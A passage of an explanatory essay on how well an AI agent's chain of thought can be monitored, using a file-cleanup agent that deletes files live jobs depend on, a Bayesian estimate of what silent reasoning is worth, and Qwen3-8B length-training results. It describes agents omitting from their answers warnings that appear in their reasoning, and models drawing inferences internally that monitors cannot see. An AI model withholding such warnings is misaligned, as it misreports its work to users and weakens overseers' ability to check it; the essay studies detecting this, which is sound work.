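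The inference the engineer's agent needed, that old does not mean unused, takes a person a second or two, so much weaker models could already have made it without writing anything. The jump from six minutes to 40 matters more for longer chains of inference. Suppose one job reads the tax table and writes a second file, another job reads that file, and payroll depends on the result. A model that can follow these links internally may decide what to delete and record only a list of dates, whereas a model that had to write the links out would leave a record of them.

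Still, a test that prevents a model from writing out its steps measures what it can do without them. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, since a model that could solve a problem silently may write out its steps when allowed to. But the trend has changed OpenAI's outlook. In 2025, Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason to worry about the scaling trends they had observed. The 2026 study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

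### What the user isn't told

A model may write an inference in its chain of thought but leave it out of its answer. Suppose a developer runs an agent on a hundred folders, each with a file that a live job reads. The agent mentions the job in its reasoning in 95 runs, but in its message to the user in only 70.

So in at least 25 runs, the reasoning contained a warning that the user never saw. The number is higher if any message included a job that was missing from the reasoning.

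An answer should leave out most of the reasoning, such as the agent's forty date comparisons. An omission does harm when the user would have acted differently had she known what was left out. The engineer would have stopped the deletion if the message had included the agent's remark about live jobs, and she would have restarted the backups if the message had mentioned them.

This failure looks the easiest to fix of those considered so far. A judge can find unreported implications by comparing the reasoning with the answer and listing the doubts that appear only in the reasoning, without having to think of the implications independently, as is necessary for undrawn ones. The developer can run that comparison before the answer goes out. The engineer can't, because she sees at most a summary of the reasoning, but she can ask for a list of doubts at the end of every message.

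A model might also notice a flaw in the request itself and not mention it. If the flaw appears in its reasoning but not in its answer, the model clearly noticed it and didn't report it. If the model identifies the flaw only when someone asks whether anything is wrong, it could have found the flaw the first time, but the question may have prompted it to look. Either way, the first answer leaves out the flaw, and the user can easily remedy this by asking. The developer needs to know whether the model missed the flaw or left it out, because that determines whether it should infer more or report more of what it has inferred.

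### What silence in the reasoning is worth

Suppose the developer reads the raw reasoning from the agent's run and finds nothing about live jobs. How confident can she be that the possibility played no part in the agent's choice? Let h be the chance, before she reads anything, that it did, and let w be the chance that the agent would write it down if it did. If the agent mentions live jobs only when they influence it, then after reading a silent text she should put the chance at

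h × (1 − w) / [h × (1 − w) + (1 − h)].

The results for Qwen3-8B on the medical questions give a rough estimate of w. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the misleading sentence in 6 percent of relevant responses before length training and 40 percent after training with the shortest target. These are not exact rates of silence, because some of those responses would have been the same without the sentence, but they give approximate values for w of 0.94 and 0.60. If h is 0.3, silence lowers the chance from 30 percent to about 2.5 percent for the original model, but only to about 15 percent for the trained one. If the agent never wrote such things down, the chance would stay at 30 percent.

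The same page of reasoning, with no mention of the consideration, can therefore be fairly good evidence or almost none, depending on the model, its training and its effort setting. To interpret it, the developer needs a value of w for this model and this kind of consideration. Nobody has measured w for passing thoughts about scheduled jobs, and it would be a mistake to use the figure from a test where the model had to take in a conspicuous sentence about a diagnosis.

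Even a high value of w wouldn't show that the agent never drew the inference, because the possibility might have come up inside the network without affecting the choice. To argue that it never came up, the developer would have to vary the evidence for a live job in several ways, over many runs, and find that neither the agent's behavior nor its activations responded. She should also check that the agent can draw the inference when asked. If it can't, the problem is a lack of ability rather than a habit of leaving things out.

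An agent's actions can show that it used an inference it didn't write. Suppose an agent cleaning up a hundred folders spares nearly every file that a live job reads and deletes nearly all the others, without querying the scheduler or mentioning jobs in its reasoning. Chance can't explain that, so the agent must be relying on something in the folders. It might be inferring which files are in use, or it might have learned only to spare files with "tax" or "payroll" in their names. Giving the files neutral names would distinguish these explanations, provided the folders still contained some other sign of which files the jobs read.
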